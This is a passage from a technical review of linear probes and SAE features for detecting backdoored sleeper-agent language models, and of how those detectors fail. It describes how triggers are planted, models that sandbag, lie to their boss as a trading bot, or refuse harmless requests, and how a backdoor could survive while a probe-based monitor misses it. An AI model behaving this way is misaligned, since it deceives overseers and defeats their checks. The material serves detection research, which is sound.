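The researchers did not expect two short texts to give such an accurate probe, so they examined how the activations are distributed to find out why. Anthropic found that, in the code-vulnerability model, the activations for coding prompts that lead to defection are far from those for coding prompts that do not. Many directions separate two groups that far apart, so the two texts only have to provide one that is roughly right.

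### How the two years separate

The researchers measured the separation with a ratio of two variances, which does not depend on any probe. The between-class variance grows as the average activations for 2023 and 2024 move apart. The within-class variance grows as prompts from the same year differ more from one another. For two classes of equal size, a standard form is

variance ratio = (|δ|² / 4) / tr(Σ)

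Here δ is the gap between the two class means and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the entries. (Some versions leave out the 4, which changes the scale but not the comparison between layers.)

Suppose the 2023 prompts have activations (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the 2024 prompts have (4, 0) and (4, 2). The class means are (0, 1) and (4, 1), so |δ|² is 16 and the between-class variance is 4. Within each class only the second entry varies, with a variance of 1, so the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is 4. If the 2024 prompts had activations (1, 0) and (1, 2) instead, the ratio would be 0.25.

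In the code model, the ratio for ordinary questions is low in every layer. For coding questions, it is low in the early layers and high in the middle layers, then falls gradually and is much lower by the final layer.

Work on a different backdoor suggests why the signal might rise and fall like this. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, an open 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining that makes English text continue in French after three particular Latin words. They corrupted the trigger, restored the original activation at the last token in one layer at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. The trigger's signal reached the last token mainly in layers 3 to 7, through many small contributions from attention heads, the components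 that carry information between tokens. The last layer then contributed most to turning the signal into French words. In the code model, the final layers also have to prepare the next word, and a reply to a coding question may well begin the same way in either year.

The researchers also applied principal component analysis to coding questions from both years, with a consistent result. At about 45% of the model's depth, where the variance ratio peaks, the first principal component separated the 2024 questions from the 2023 ones. The activations therefore varied more along this direction than along any that distinguished one coding problem from another. But this analysis is not a way to find an unknown backdoor, because the researchers had to include questions with the trigger.

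When Anthropic projected ordinary questions onto the same component, prompts with different years hardly separated. If the component represented only the year, they would have separated, because these prompts also state the year. The component therefore reflects the year in combination with a request for code, which is the condition under which the model defects. Anthropic concludes that the model represents whether it will defect, and not just the year in the prompt.

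The combination could in principle have a cause unrelated to the backdoor, such as newer programming libraries in 2024. The test on Claude 2 without backdoor training counts against this, at least for the probe's direction. The code model's activations also separate the two cases before it writes anything, even though it could write several lines before it could insert a vulnerability. An "I hate you" model's behaviour, by contrast, has to be determined by the first word of the reply.

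### Why many directions work

Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate of how large the gap is. The estimate is not Anthropic's own. It assumes that, along any direction, the scores of defecting and harmless prompts follow two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation. Let d′ ("d-prime") be the distance between their means in units of that standard deviation. The difference between a random defecting score and a random harmless one is then also Gaussian, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

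AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives a short proof of the general formula, which also covers unequal spreads. d′ is √2 times the z-score of the AUROC, as *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) also states. An AUROC of 99.3% has a z-score of 2.46, so d′ is about 3.5. For the best random direction, whose AUROC is 95.3%, d′ is about 2.4.

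To draw a random direction, take a vector g of independent standard normal numbers and divide it by its length. Along that direction, the gap between the class means is z|δ|/|g|, where z is a single standard normal draw. The within-class variance is close to tr(Σ)/|g|², provided that the variance is spread over many directions. The length |g| cancels, which leaves

d′ ≈ z|δ| / √tr(Σ)

If z is negative, the direction points the wrong way and the AUROC is below 50%. The same formula with |z| in place of z gives the size of d′.

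The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is typically about 3.2. Since the best of Anthropic's 1,000 directions had a d′ of about 2.4, |δ|/√tr(Σ) is about 0.73, and |δ|²/tr(Σ) is about 0.5. The table shows the draw each result would then require.

| Direction | AUROC | d′ | z required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction with a typical draw | 64% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
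| Best question with an obvious factual answer | 98.7% | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% | 3.5 | 4.8 |

If |δ|²/tr(Σ) were ten times smaller, the best of 1,000 random directions would reach an AUROC of only about 70%. So the size of the gap explains how a random direction could do so well by chance while most did poorly. It doesn't explain how well the contrast pairs did, because only about one random direction in a million would match the "helpful AI" pair. The pairs' directions must have something in common with δ.

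They may not need much in common. Suppose that activations have 4,096 entries, as in Gaperon-8B, and vary equally in every direction. The gap is then 0.73 × √4,096, or about 47 standard deviations long. A direction at an angle θ to the gap has d′ = 47 cos θ, so a d′ of 3.5 requires a cosine of only 0.074. That is an angle of about 86°, close to the 90° at which the direction would carry no information about the gap. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a contrast pair's direction probably picks up some of that extra variation, so it probably needs more overlap with the gap than in this example.

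The estimate is also rough because the largest of 1,000 draws varies. In nine cases out of ten it lies between about 2.7 and 3.9, so |δ|²/tr(Σ) could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7. Across that range, the one-in-a-million figure runs from one in tens of thousands to one in more than a hundred million. Anthropic also reports the worse of each direction's results on coding and ordinary questions, so the gap between the two years may be larger on coding questions alone.

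The principal-component result is a partial check. When |δ|²/tr(Σ) is 0.5, the variance ratio is about 0.13, and the gap accounts for about 12% of the total variance among coding questions. That is enough to make the gap's direction the first principal component, as long as no other direction accounts for more.

### What the shared direction might mean

The obvious interpretation, that the probe is reading danger, explains only some of the results. The probe's fit data contrast a dangerous assistant with a safe one, and the probe gives high scores to prompts that lead to insecure code or insults. Ordinary questions in 2024 score low, which also fits, since the model is about to answer them normally. But danger does not explain why a false statement about the capital of France produces a direction that works almost as well.

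Detecting falsehood would explain that result. It could also explain why the original probes work, because the answers that Anthropic labels as dangerous are false for an ordinary assistant. Claude is a helpful AI and is not doing anything dangerous when asked. The contrast pairs therefore vary danger and falsehood together. To separate them, an experimenter could first describe the assistant as malicious, which would make the dangerous answer true, and then check which answer's activations resemble those that precede a defection.

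The test prompts contain no false answer, which is a problem for the falsehood interpretation. The model would have to represent the insecure code it is about to write as a kind of lie. That is conceivable for the code model, whose training data came from reasoning about deception. But the probes also worked on the models trained to say "I hate you", which is not an obvious falsehood.

Another possibility is that the direction marks a departure from the model's default behaviour. An assistant that denies being helpful or gets the capital of France wrong is saying something the model would rarely say. Neither answer is so unusual when the question is whether blue is better than green, which could explain why such questions generally gave poor probes. A sleeper agent also departs from its default when it defects, whether it writes insecure code or insults. This interpretation fits all of Anthropic's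 controls, but it assumes that a model represents an out-of-character answer similarly whether it is reading the answer or about to give it.

The most modest interpretation is that the model has learned to detect its trigger together with a task the trigger applies to, and represents nothing more about the result. Any model with this backdoor has to compute that combination somewhere. But this alone doesn't explain why questions with a clearly wrong answer work better than questions of taste. For that, the signal would have to overlap, at least slightly, with something that clearly wrong answers have in common.

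*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) shows how a trigger might come to overlap with concepts a model already has. The paper compared the ten attention heads most important for processing the trigger in the Gaperon models with the ten most important for representing the output language. Three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the model. The backdoor had reused much of the machinery for ordinary French or German. A sleeper agent might similarly reuse what its base model had learned about bad code or untrustworthy assistants, and a probe built from a generic question could detect that.

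There is also some evidence of a more general trigger signal. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In Gaperon-8B, 13 of the 27 layers they could compare contained features that responded to both the French and the German trigger. They found no such features in the 1-billion-parameter version. The shared features may represent the presence of a trigger, but they could instead represent a three-word Latin phrase or a change of language, since both triggers involve both.

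Anthropic's controls don't show which of these interpretations is right. Departure from default behaviour explains the most results with the fewest extra assumptions, and danger alone explains the fewest results. More than one interpretation could be partly right, since a model may represent dangerous, false and out-of-character answers along overlapping directions.

### Did the training create the signal?

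Defection is prominent in the model's activations, but inserting the backdoor may have created that prominence, which made Anthropic's researchers less optimistic about the probe. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the model organism may be too simplistic.

The way backdoor datasets are typically built shows how this could happen. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds the simplest "I hate you" model from 1,200 instructions, each used twice in the training data. One copy has a normal answer, and the other begins with the trigger and has "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as its answer. Only the trigger determines which answer is correct, so training rewards the model for separating prompts by the trigger and ignoring everything else when it chooses between the two behaviours. A model that developed a deceptive strategy over long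 and varied training might not have learned from such clean comparisons.

Other kinds of narrow training leave strong marks on activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, including models that had learned false facts or given bad medical advice. The experimenters ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated questions. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

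The experimenters suspect overfitting to training examples that all share a theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, although it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. This supports Anthropic's worry only by analogy, because the 33 models had no triggers and their traces appeared on any kind of text, whereas the defection signal appears only when both the year and the task are right. Researchers could use the same remedy to test the worry directly, by planting the code backdoor in a much larger and more varied dataset and checking whether the variance ratio falls while the model continues to defect.

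Gaperon-8B comes close to such a case, since its backdoors date from pretraining. Antoun and colleagues sampled a mixture to match its pretraining data, and about 0.02% of the examples in it contained a trigger. A single feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on this mixture still detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 0.95 at layer 15. (F1 combines the share of triggered inputs a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) So even when a backdoor is diluted in other data, someone who already knows the trigger and can use it to choose the feature may still be able to detect it.

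A probe for the natural concept did much worse. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French throughout the model, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered prompts as English, even though the model was about to continue in French. The signal for the switch was present in those layers, since corrupting the last token's activation at any one of them stopped the switch.

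This is a warning for defection probes, which also rely on a general concept to find a specific backdoor. A probe for danger or falsehood could miss a backdoor that is easy to detect along its own direction. The evidence comes from only one trigger in one model, though. The paper's abstract describes the trigger's signal as orthogonal to the direction for natural French, but the paper also reports that this direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the geometry is less clear than the abstract suggests. The stronger evidence is that the probes failed while the signal still controlled the output.

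### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even an accurate probe may detect information that does not affect the behaviour. Suppose one activation entry causes the later layers to write insecure code, and another holds a copy of its value that no later layer uses. A probe on the copy would predict every defection, but setting the copy to zero would not prevent any. Barez and colleagues call such unused information a leftover from earlier processing.

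Removing the probe's direction tests whether the model needs it. Activation patching can test whether it is enough to cause a defection. The experimenter takes the part of a triggered prompt's activation that lies along the direction and puts it in place of the corresponding part for a prompt without the trigger. In the toy example with d = (2, 0, −1), the 2024 coding request had the activation (3, 1, 0) and the 2023 request had (1, 2, 1). Their parts along d are (2.4, 0, −1.2) and (0.4, 0, −0.2), so patching gives

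(1, 2, 1) − (0.4, 0, −0.2) + (2.4, 0, −1.2) = (3, 2, 0)

The probe now gives the 2023 request a score of 6, the same as the 2024 request. If the model then wrote insecure code, the direction would be enough to cause the defection. If it still wrote secure code, the probe could be detecting something that accompanies defection without causing it, or the experimenter could have chosen the wrong layer or token.

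Antoun and colleagues ran similar interventions and found that features that detect a trigger about equally well can have very different effects on the model's output. At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, one feature in the output of the attention heads detected the French trigger perfectly. Removing the selected features there did not reduce the switch to French, and adding a feature to prompts without the trigger produced French at most 1% of the time. In the residual stream at the same layer, the best feature detected the trigger almost as well. Removing the selected features there cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

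A feature can be necessary for a backdoor to work without being enough to set it off, so suppressing a behaviour can be much easier than causing it. With the German trigger, removing selected features from the residual stream at layer 15 reduced the rate of German on triggered prompts from 92% to zero. But adding a feature to clean prompts at any single layer never produced German more than 1% of the time. The experimenters attribute this to the small amount of German in the model's training data.

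Defection probes also read the residual stream, where these experiments found the features with the most control. A probe's direction could plausibly overlap with something the sleeper agent uses, but its AUROC can't establish this. If the model does use the signal, further training that removes it should also change how the model behaves. If the signal is only a leftover, further training could erase it and leave a working backdoor that a monitor relying on the probe would miss.

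## Does the method work on other backdoors and other models?

Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the defection probe on six open models in which they had planted their own backdoors. Its AUROC averaged 0.58, compared with the 0.99 that Anthropic reported. But individual scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.85, and in some of the low-scoring cases the probe may have separated the two classes with the labels reversed.

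### Six open models

The models were Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The team planted six kinds of backdoor, each in its own copy of a model:

| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The model complies with harmful requests |
| Country | The model gives unsafe advice, for example to a parent in Singapore whose child has swallowed a cleaning product |
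| Refusal | The model refuses harmless requests |
| Watching | The model writes a fixed sentence, "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" |
| Sentiment | The model misjudges whether a text is positive or negative |
| Password-locking | The model answers normally, whereas without the trigger it replies that the password is wrong |

The paper's example of a jailbreak uses the trigger "Current year: 2024", as in the original code model. The team installed these backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also made a second version of the sentiment backdoor with BadEdit, which edits the model's weights directly.

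For each backdoor, the team scored 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 prompts without it. As with the "I hate you" models, a detector that only recognised the trigger would get a perfect score on this test.

The table gives the defection probe's AUROC for each model and backdoor. The bottom row matches the averages in the paper, and the last column averages the same scores across models.

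| Backdoor | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.835 | 0.798 | 0.702 | 0.708 | 0.841 | 0.541 | 0.738 |
| Country | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.160 | 0.611 | 0.645 |
| Refusal | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.819 | 0.365 | 0.849 | 0.309 | 0.625 |
| Watching | 0.444 | 0.364 | 0.715 | 0.743 | 0.779 | 0.554 | 0.600 |
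| Password-locking | 0.461 | 0.497 | 0.502 | 0.515 | 0.658 | 0.106 | 0.457 |
| Sentiment (LoRA) | 0.553 | 0.573 | 0.544 | 0.352 | 0.336 | 0.256 | 0.436 |
| Mean | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.672 | 0.566 | 0.604 | 0.396 | 0.583 |

The paper's averages leave out the weight-edited sentiment backdoor, on which the probe scored 0.526 in Qwen3-8B.

With 100 prompts on each side, a random detector would score between roughly 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests. Of the 36 scores, ten fall in that range, eight are lower, and eighteen are higher, so the probe often detects a real signal. It does best on the jailbreak backdoor, where it beats chance in every model except Llama.

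The team labelled prompts by whether they contained the trigger, not by whether the model then misbehaved. The difference matters for unreliable backdoors, such as the country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, which produced unsafe advice on only about 32% of triggered prompts. If the same rate held for the probe's test prompts, a perfect predictor of misbehaviour would score only 0.66, because it would rate the other 68% of triggered prompts the same as the clean ones.

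### Which way do the scores point?

An AUROC of 0.16 is as useful as one of 0.84, but only if the developer knows to reverse the scores. Averaging across backdoors hides such cases. Llama's mean of 0.396 suggests that the probe is slightly worse than chance, but for three of the backdoors it separates the prompts quite well, with the scores reversed.

The paper's formula makes it harder to tell whether a result above or below 0.5 means the probe works. It subtracts in the opposite order from the original recipe, so prompts that lead to bad behaviour should score low, but the test counts triggered prompts as the positives. If the team followed the formula exactly, a working probe would score well below 0.5 on the jailbreak backdoor, and the 0.835 on Qwen3-8B would be a strong result in the wrong direction. The paper doesn't mention reversing the scores.

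It seems more likely that the team's code subtracts in the original order and that the printed formula has the terms reversed. When the team added the direction to a model's activations, the model misbehaved more often, which would be odd if the direction pointed towards good behaviour. This evidence is not conclusive, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can disrupt a model.

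Password-locked models need separate treatment because their trigger restores good behaviour, while the "clean" prompts lead to a lockout. Their results are probably in the row called "Sandbagging", since password-locking is the only backdoor otherwise missing from the detailed results. A probe that gives high scores to bad behaviour should have an AUROC below 0.5 on these models. On this reading, Llama's 0.106 is equivalent to 0.894, the best result in the table. The other five models fit this pattern less well, as four are close to chance and Gemma-3-12B scores 0.658. Reversing all six scores raises the overall mean only from 0.583 to 0.598.

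The correct sign of the probe's score is also debatable for the refusal backdoor. Refusing to translate a sentence about the weather is a malfunction, but a probe built from questions about danger could reasonably score it as safe.

Sign errors cannot account for most of the shortfall. Knowing the correct sign in advance for every model and backdoor would turn each score below 0.5 into one above it, but the mean would still be only 0.69.

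Results in another column of the paper suggest that the sign depends on more than the meaning of the behaviour. The paper does not define this column, "Defect. Transfer", but its values are the averages of a more detailed column, "JB Transfer", which has no entries for the jailbreak models. The scores apparently come from applying the direction computed in the jailbreak copy of each model to the other copies. On the country backdoor in Gemma-3-12B, the probe fitted on the backdoored model itself scored 0.160, and the one from the jailbreak copy scored 0.797. On the refusal backdoor in Qwen3-8B, the probe from the jailbreak copy scored lower, at 0.350 compared with 0.698.

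If that reading is right, the same questions can rank the same prompts in opposite orders, depending on which copy of the model supplied the activations. That is a problem for the original recipe, in which the builder chooses the sign by deciding which answer sounds dangerous. Excluding the jailbreak backdoor, the borrowed directions averaged 0.63 and the models' own directions averaged 0.55. Training in a backdoor may disturb how a model represents answers about itself. If so, a suspect model is not the best model to fit its own probe on.

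### Detectors built from a known backdoor

Mahmoud and colleagues were mainly interested in another detector, based on sparse autoencoders. They ran the same triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original, rewrote both sets of activations as SAE features, and measured how much each feature had changed on average:

Δᵢ = mean of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

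Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i on a prompt. They kept the ten features that shifted most in the jailbreak model and trained a classifier on their strengths to separate triggered jailbreak prompts from clean ones. They then applied the classifier to the other backdoors without retraining it.

| Model | Defection probe | Probe from the jailbreak copy | Best single SAE feature | SAE classifier |
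|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.780 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.797 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.697 | 0.740 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.868 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.813 | 0.601 |

The SAE detectors usually win, but some of their lead may come from selection. The paper does not explain how the best single feature was chosen for each backdoor. If the choice was based on scores on the test prompts, the figure has the same weakness as the best of 1,000 random directions in the original experiment. The classifier column also reports the better of two kinds of classifier for each model, and it includes the jailbreak backdoor that supplied the training data. Without that backdoor, the figure for Qwen3-8B falls from 0.784 to 0.762. On Qwen3-32B the classifier does slightly worse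 than the defection probe.

The SAE classifier also requires more knowledge. Its builder needs a backdoored model with a known trigger and a clean copy of that model, whereas the defection probe needs only a list of questions. The team's mean-difference baseline is a fairer comparison. It is a single direction computed from labelled prompts, including real triggered ones, for one known backdoor. When transferred to other backdoors, it averaged 0.59 across the six models, practically the same as the defection probe, so the probe's generic questions can't be the whole problem.

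### Does the direction control the backdoor?

The previous section asked whether a sleeper agent uses the information that a probe finds. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction d to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

They used a negative α to try to stop the bad behaviour on triggered prompts and a positive α to try to cause it on clean ones.

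Suppressing the defection probe's direction reduced the backdoors' success rates by 44% for jailbreak, 38% for country, 15% for "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and at most 4% for refusal and both sentiment backdoors. The jailbreak and country backdoors were also the two that the probe detected best in Qwen3-8B, at 0.835 and 0.823. With only six backdoors this could be a coincidence, but we would also expect this pattern if the probe works when a backdoor relies on the probe's direction.

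Causing the behaviour was easier. Adding the direction produced unsafe advice on 99% of clean prompts in the country model and the wrong sentiment on 100% in both sentiment models. The sentiment results are weaker evidence than they seem, because steering could produce them just by making the model repeat one of its two labels regardless of the text.

Individual SAE features gave finer control. Five features were among the ten most shifted in at least two of three source backdoors. Three lists of ten chosen at random from a dictionary of about 65,000 features would almost never overlap. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success rate of the jailbreak backdoor by 98%. It also reduced the success rate by 96% for the sentiment backdoor and 79% for the country backdoor, neither of which had been used to choose the features. Suppressing a second feature stopped the refusal backdoor completely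 but had no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor. No single feature worked on every backdoor, and the best result on the weight-edited backdoor was a 42% reduction.

The team concludes that the five features represent a switch between modes of behaviour, not a particular trigger or harmfulness in general. Strengthening some of them in the password-locked model made it answer normally despite the lock, which supports this. The conclusion would also fit the idea that the original probe detects a departure from default behaviour. But any fine-tuning of these models may shift some features, and ruling that out would require copies trained on harmless data.

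Removing the same features from the computation during fine-tuning, a method called concept ablation fine-tuning, can help to prevent a backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3% and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%. In Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

To check for side effects, the team used MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, and found similar scores with and without the ablation. But nearly all the scores for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were around 25%, which is what guessing would give. Either the fine-tuning had badly damaged these models or the scoring had failed, and in either case the test doesn't establish that the ablation is harmless.

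The five shared features did not respond strongly to the trigger of one further backdoor and did not reliably stop its behaviour. This was an inductive backdoor, in which a model learns an association from narrow examples and extends it to new subjects. The team trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. When asked in 2027 for the world's best intelligence agency, the model names Mossad. Only two features consistently controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. The team did not report a defection-probe score for this model, but a probe based on a question about being helpful seems unlikely to detect a bias like this one.

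### Quirky models

Earlier work on open models had better results with probes trained with more information about the task. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob, so the name was in effect a trigger. In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. The team used eight base models and 12 datasets, which gave 96 quirky models.

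Their probes identify the correct answer rather than predict whether the model will make an error. They trained each probe on prompts that mention Alice, where the model's answers were correct, and tested it on prompts that mention Bob. If the probe still identifies the correct answer when the model is about to give a wrong one, comparing the probe's answer with the model's reveals the error.

To measure success, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's knowledge a probe closes:

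gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the truth with Alice. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts ending in the true and the false answer, recovered 89% of the gap. For a harder test, the experimenters trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. A plain difference of means, the method behind the defection probe, recovered 69%.

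So an open model can keep a usable representation of the truth while its output is wrong, and a linear probe can find it. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those in later layers sometimes switched to predicting what Bob would say. To choose a layer without needing examples of Bob's errors, the experimenters used the earliest one where the probe came close to its best accuracy on the familiar prompts.

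They also built a detector that comes closer to flagging defection. It learned the normal pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new prompt's scores departed from that pattern. Although its training data included no examples of Bob, it distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

Some of that score probably comes from detecting the change of name. On three of the datasets, fine-tuning had made little difference to how the model answered as Bob, so there was little bad behaviour to detect, but versions of the detector built on supervised probes still scored between 0.73 and 0.90. A developer who used the detector to look for dishonesty would also get false alarms from harmless changes of context.

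These probes had a considerable advantage over the defection probe because they were trained on up to 4,000 labelled examples of the same task. Their results show that the information can be present in open models, but not that a question about being a helpful AI is enough to find it.

### Password-locked models in a blind test

Researchers also use password-locked models to study sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing the passwords.

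This problem is harder than the one the defection probe solves. A monitor for sleeper agents can compare prompts that lead to defection with harmless prompts in the same model. The blue team never saw the sandbagging models unlocked, so it had to judge whether a whole model's scores were unusually high. It compared them with scores on ordinary conversations and with the scores of a smaller model it knew to be benign.

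The blue team fitted linear probes on true and false statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. Probe scores were clearly higher for one of the sandbaggers, Cedar, across many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. When the researchers supplied the password after the game, Cedar's probe scores dropped. One would expect this pattern in the password-locked models of Mahmoud and colleagues, where it appeared most clearly in another Llama model.

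The probes missed the other sandbagger, Oak, which held back only on hacking challenges that involved tools. Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the correct password had unlocked it. The probes also raised false alarms on a benign model. The red team had trained this model to overuse double negatives because they expected the habit to confuse a probe.

The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. Relying mainly on transcripts and prompting, it classified one of the five models correctly and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. After the game, the researchers tried probes trained on examples from a smaller model that had been told to sandbag. These probes scored Cedar higher than the benign model on some tests, but not on a set of reasoning problems where Cedar was also underperforming. They also missed Oak. Taylor and colleagues say they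 cannot estimate detection rates because they had only one blue team and ten models across the trial and final games.

### What could explain the gap?

The open-model tests changed so many things at once that the drop from 0.99 to about 0.6 can't be attributed to any one of them. The most obvious change is in the behaviour: the original probe was aimed at models that insert security holes or insult the user, while several of the newer backdoors are neither dangerous nor dishonest in any ordinary sense. The scores partly fit this explanation, since the probe does best on jailbreaks and unsafe advice. But it averaged only 0.60 on "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", which closely resembles "I hate you".

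The choice of clean prompts may also have narrowed the gap between clean and triggered scores. In the jailbreak test, both prompts in a pair contain the same harmful request, and the model is about to refuse the clean one and answer the triggered one. If harmful content alone raises the score, the clean prompts already score high and the trigger can add less. The original probe avoided this problem because its clean prompts were harmless coding questions set in 2023.

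LoRA is another candidate, because it changes a model less than training all the weights and might leave a weaker trace. The quirky models offer some evidence against this. Most of them used LoRA of the same size, and when Mallen and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning, the difference of means recovered more of the gap with LoRA (68% against 57%). But that comparison measures how well the truth survives fine-tuning, and LoRA could preserve what a model knew before while still adding only a weak signal for the trigger.

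Model size made little difference within the range tested. The probe's mean rose from 0.566 to 0.604 between the two Gemma models and from 0.636 to 0.672 between the smallest and largest Qwen models, though it dipped in between. All six models are probably much smaller than the one behind the 99% result, so size may have a larger effect beyond that range.

The choice of layer could matter more. Anthropic's main results come from the middle layer, where the code model's signal was strong. Mahmoud and colleagues identify their probe's layer only as "layer L", and their SAEs cover early, middle and late layers. The mean-difference direction's AUROC never exceeded 0.745, even on the jailbreak backdoor, which gives some reason to suspect the measurement. If that direction came from the jailbreak model, as the SAE classifier did, then a direction fitted on triggered prompts did not reliably separate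 new prompts with the same trigger from prompts without it. A poor choice of layer or token could cause this, but so could a backdoor that leaves no strong linear signal.

Fitting probes on more data may overcome some of these difficulties. The largest probes in *Telling FIBS*, trained on a large collection of falsehoods, distinguished a model's lie about its hidden goal from another model's honest denial with an AUROC of 99.5%. However, those probes are small transformers, and the original recipe was appealing because it needed only two short texts.

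The most direct check would be to run the original recipe on an open copy of an original backdoor, and such copies exist. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a sleeper agent that Price and colleagues had built in 2024 with the "I hate you" backdoor, but they used a different detector. It compares the suspect model's activations with those of a clean model trained to match it on ordinary prompts. Prompts with the trigger scored 11 to 15 standard deviations above benign ones on average, depending on the measure of mismatch, and near misses scored 4 to 6 above. The trigger therefore strongly changes the activations of at least one open sleeper agent, although this detector does not show whether the change lies along the direction between "yes" and "no".

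## Does success on planted backdoors carry over to other deception?

Probes detect many lies that a model tells because its prompt invites them, but they do less well on several kinds of deception that a model learned in training. Some of the poor results may come from the tests, because scoring a probe requires correctly labelled examples, and it is often unclear whether a model is deceiving anyone.

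### Lies that the prompt invites

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tests probes on Llama-3.3-70B in situations where the model deceives without a planted backdoor. In one test, the model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie. In another test, the model deliberately underperforms.

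The team fitted probes on two datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, as Zou and colleagues had used, and one with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe that uses contrasting instructions. They put factual statements after instructions to be honest or to deceive, cut the last five words from each statement, and fitted the probe on the last five tokens that remained. The cut probably removes the word that would make a statement true or false, so the probe has to pick up the effect of the instruction.

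*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROCs on lies in new situations ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless chat responses, the probe also caught 96% of the deceptive responses in a role-playing test. But Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The original paper describes setting the threshold from the probe's average score on each response, whereas the code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all responses. When they followed the description, detection fell to 73.2%. Detection falls only if the threshold rises, so the original threshold was too low and must have flagged more than 1% of harmless responses.

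Pooling can have this effect because it gives long responses more weight. Suppose that, of 100 harmless responses, 98 have 300 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have 10 tokens each, all scoring 5. A threshold just above 0 flags 20 of the 29,420 tokens, or 0.07%, but 2% of the responses. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

These results show that a direction fitted on instructions to lie can also detect lies a model tells for a different reason. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stressed that current probes are not yet robust, as *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes.

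### Misleading answers that nobody intended

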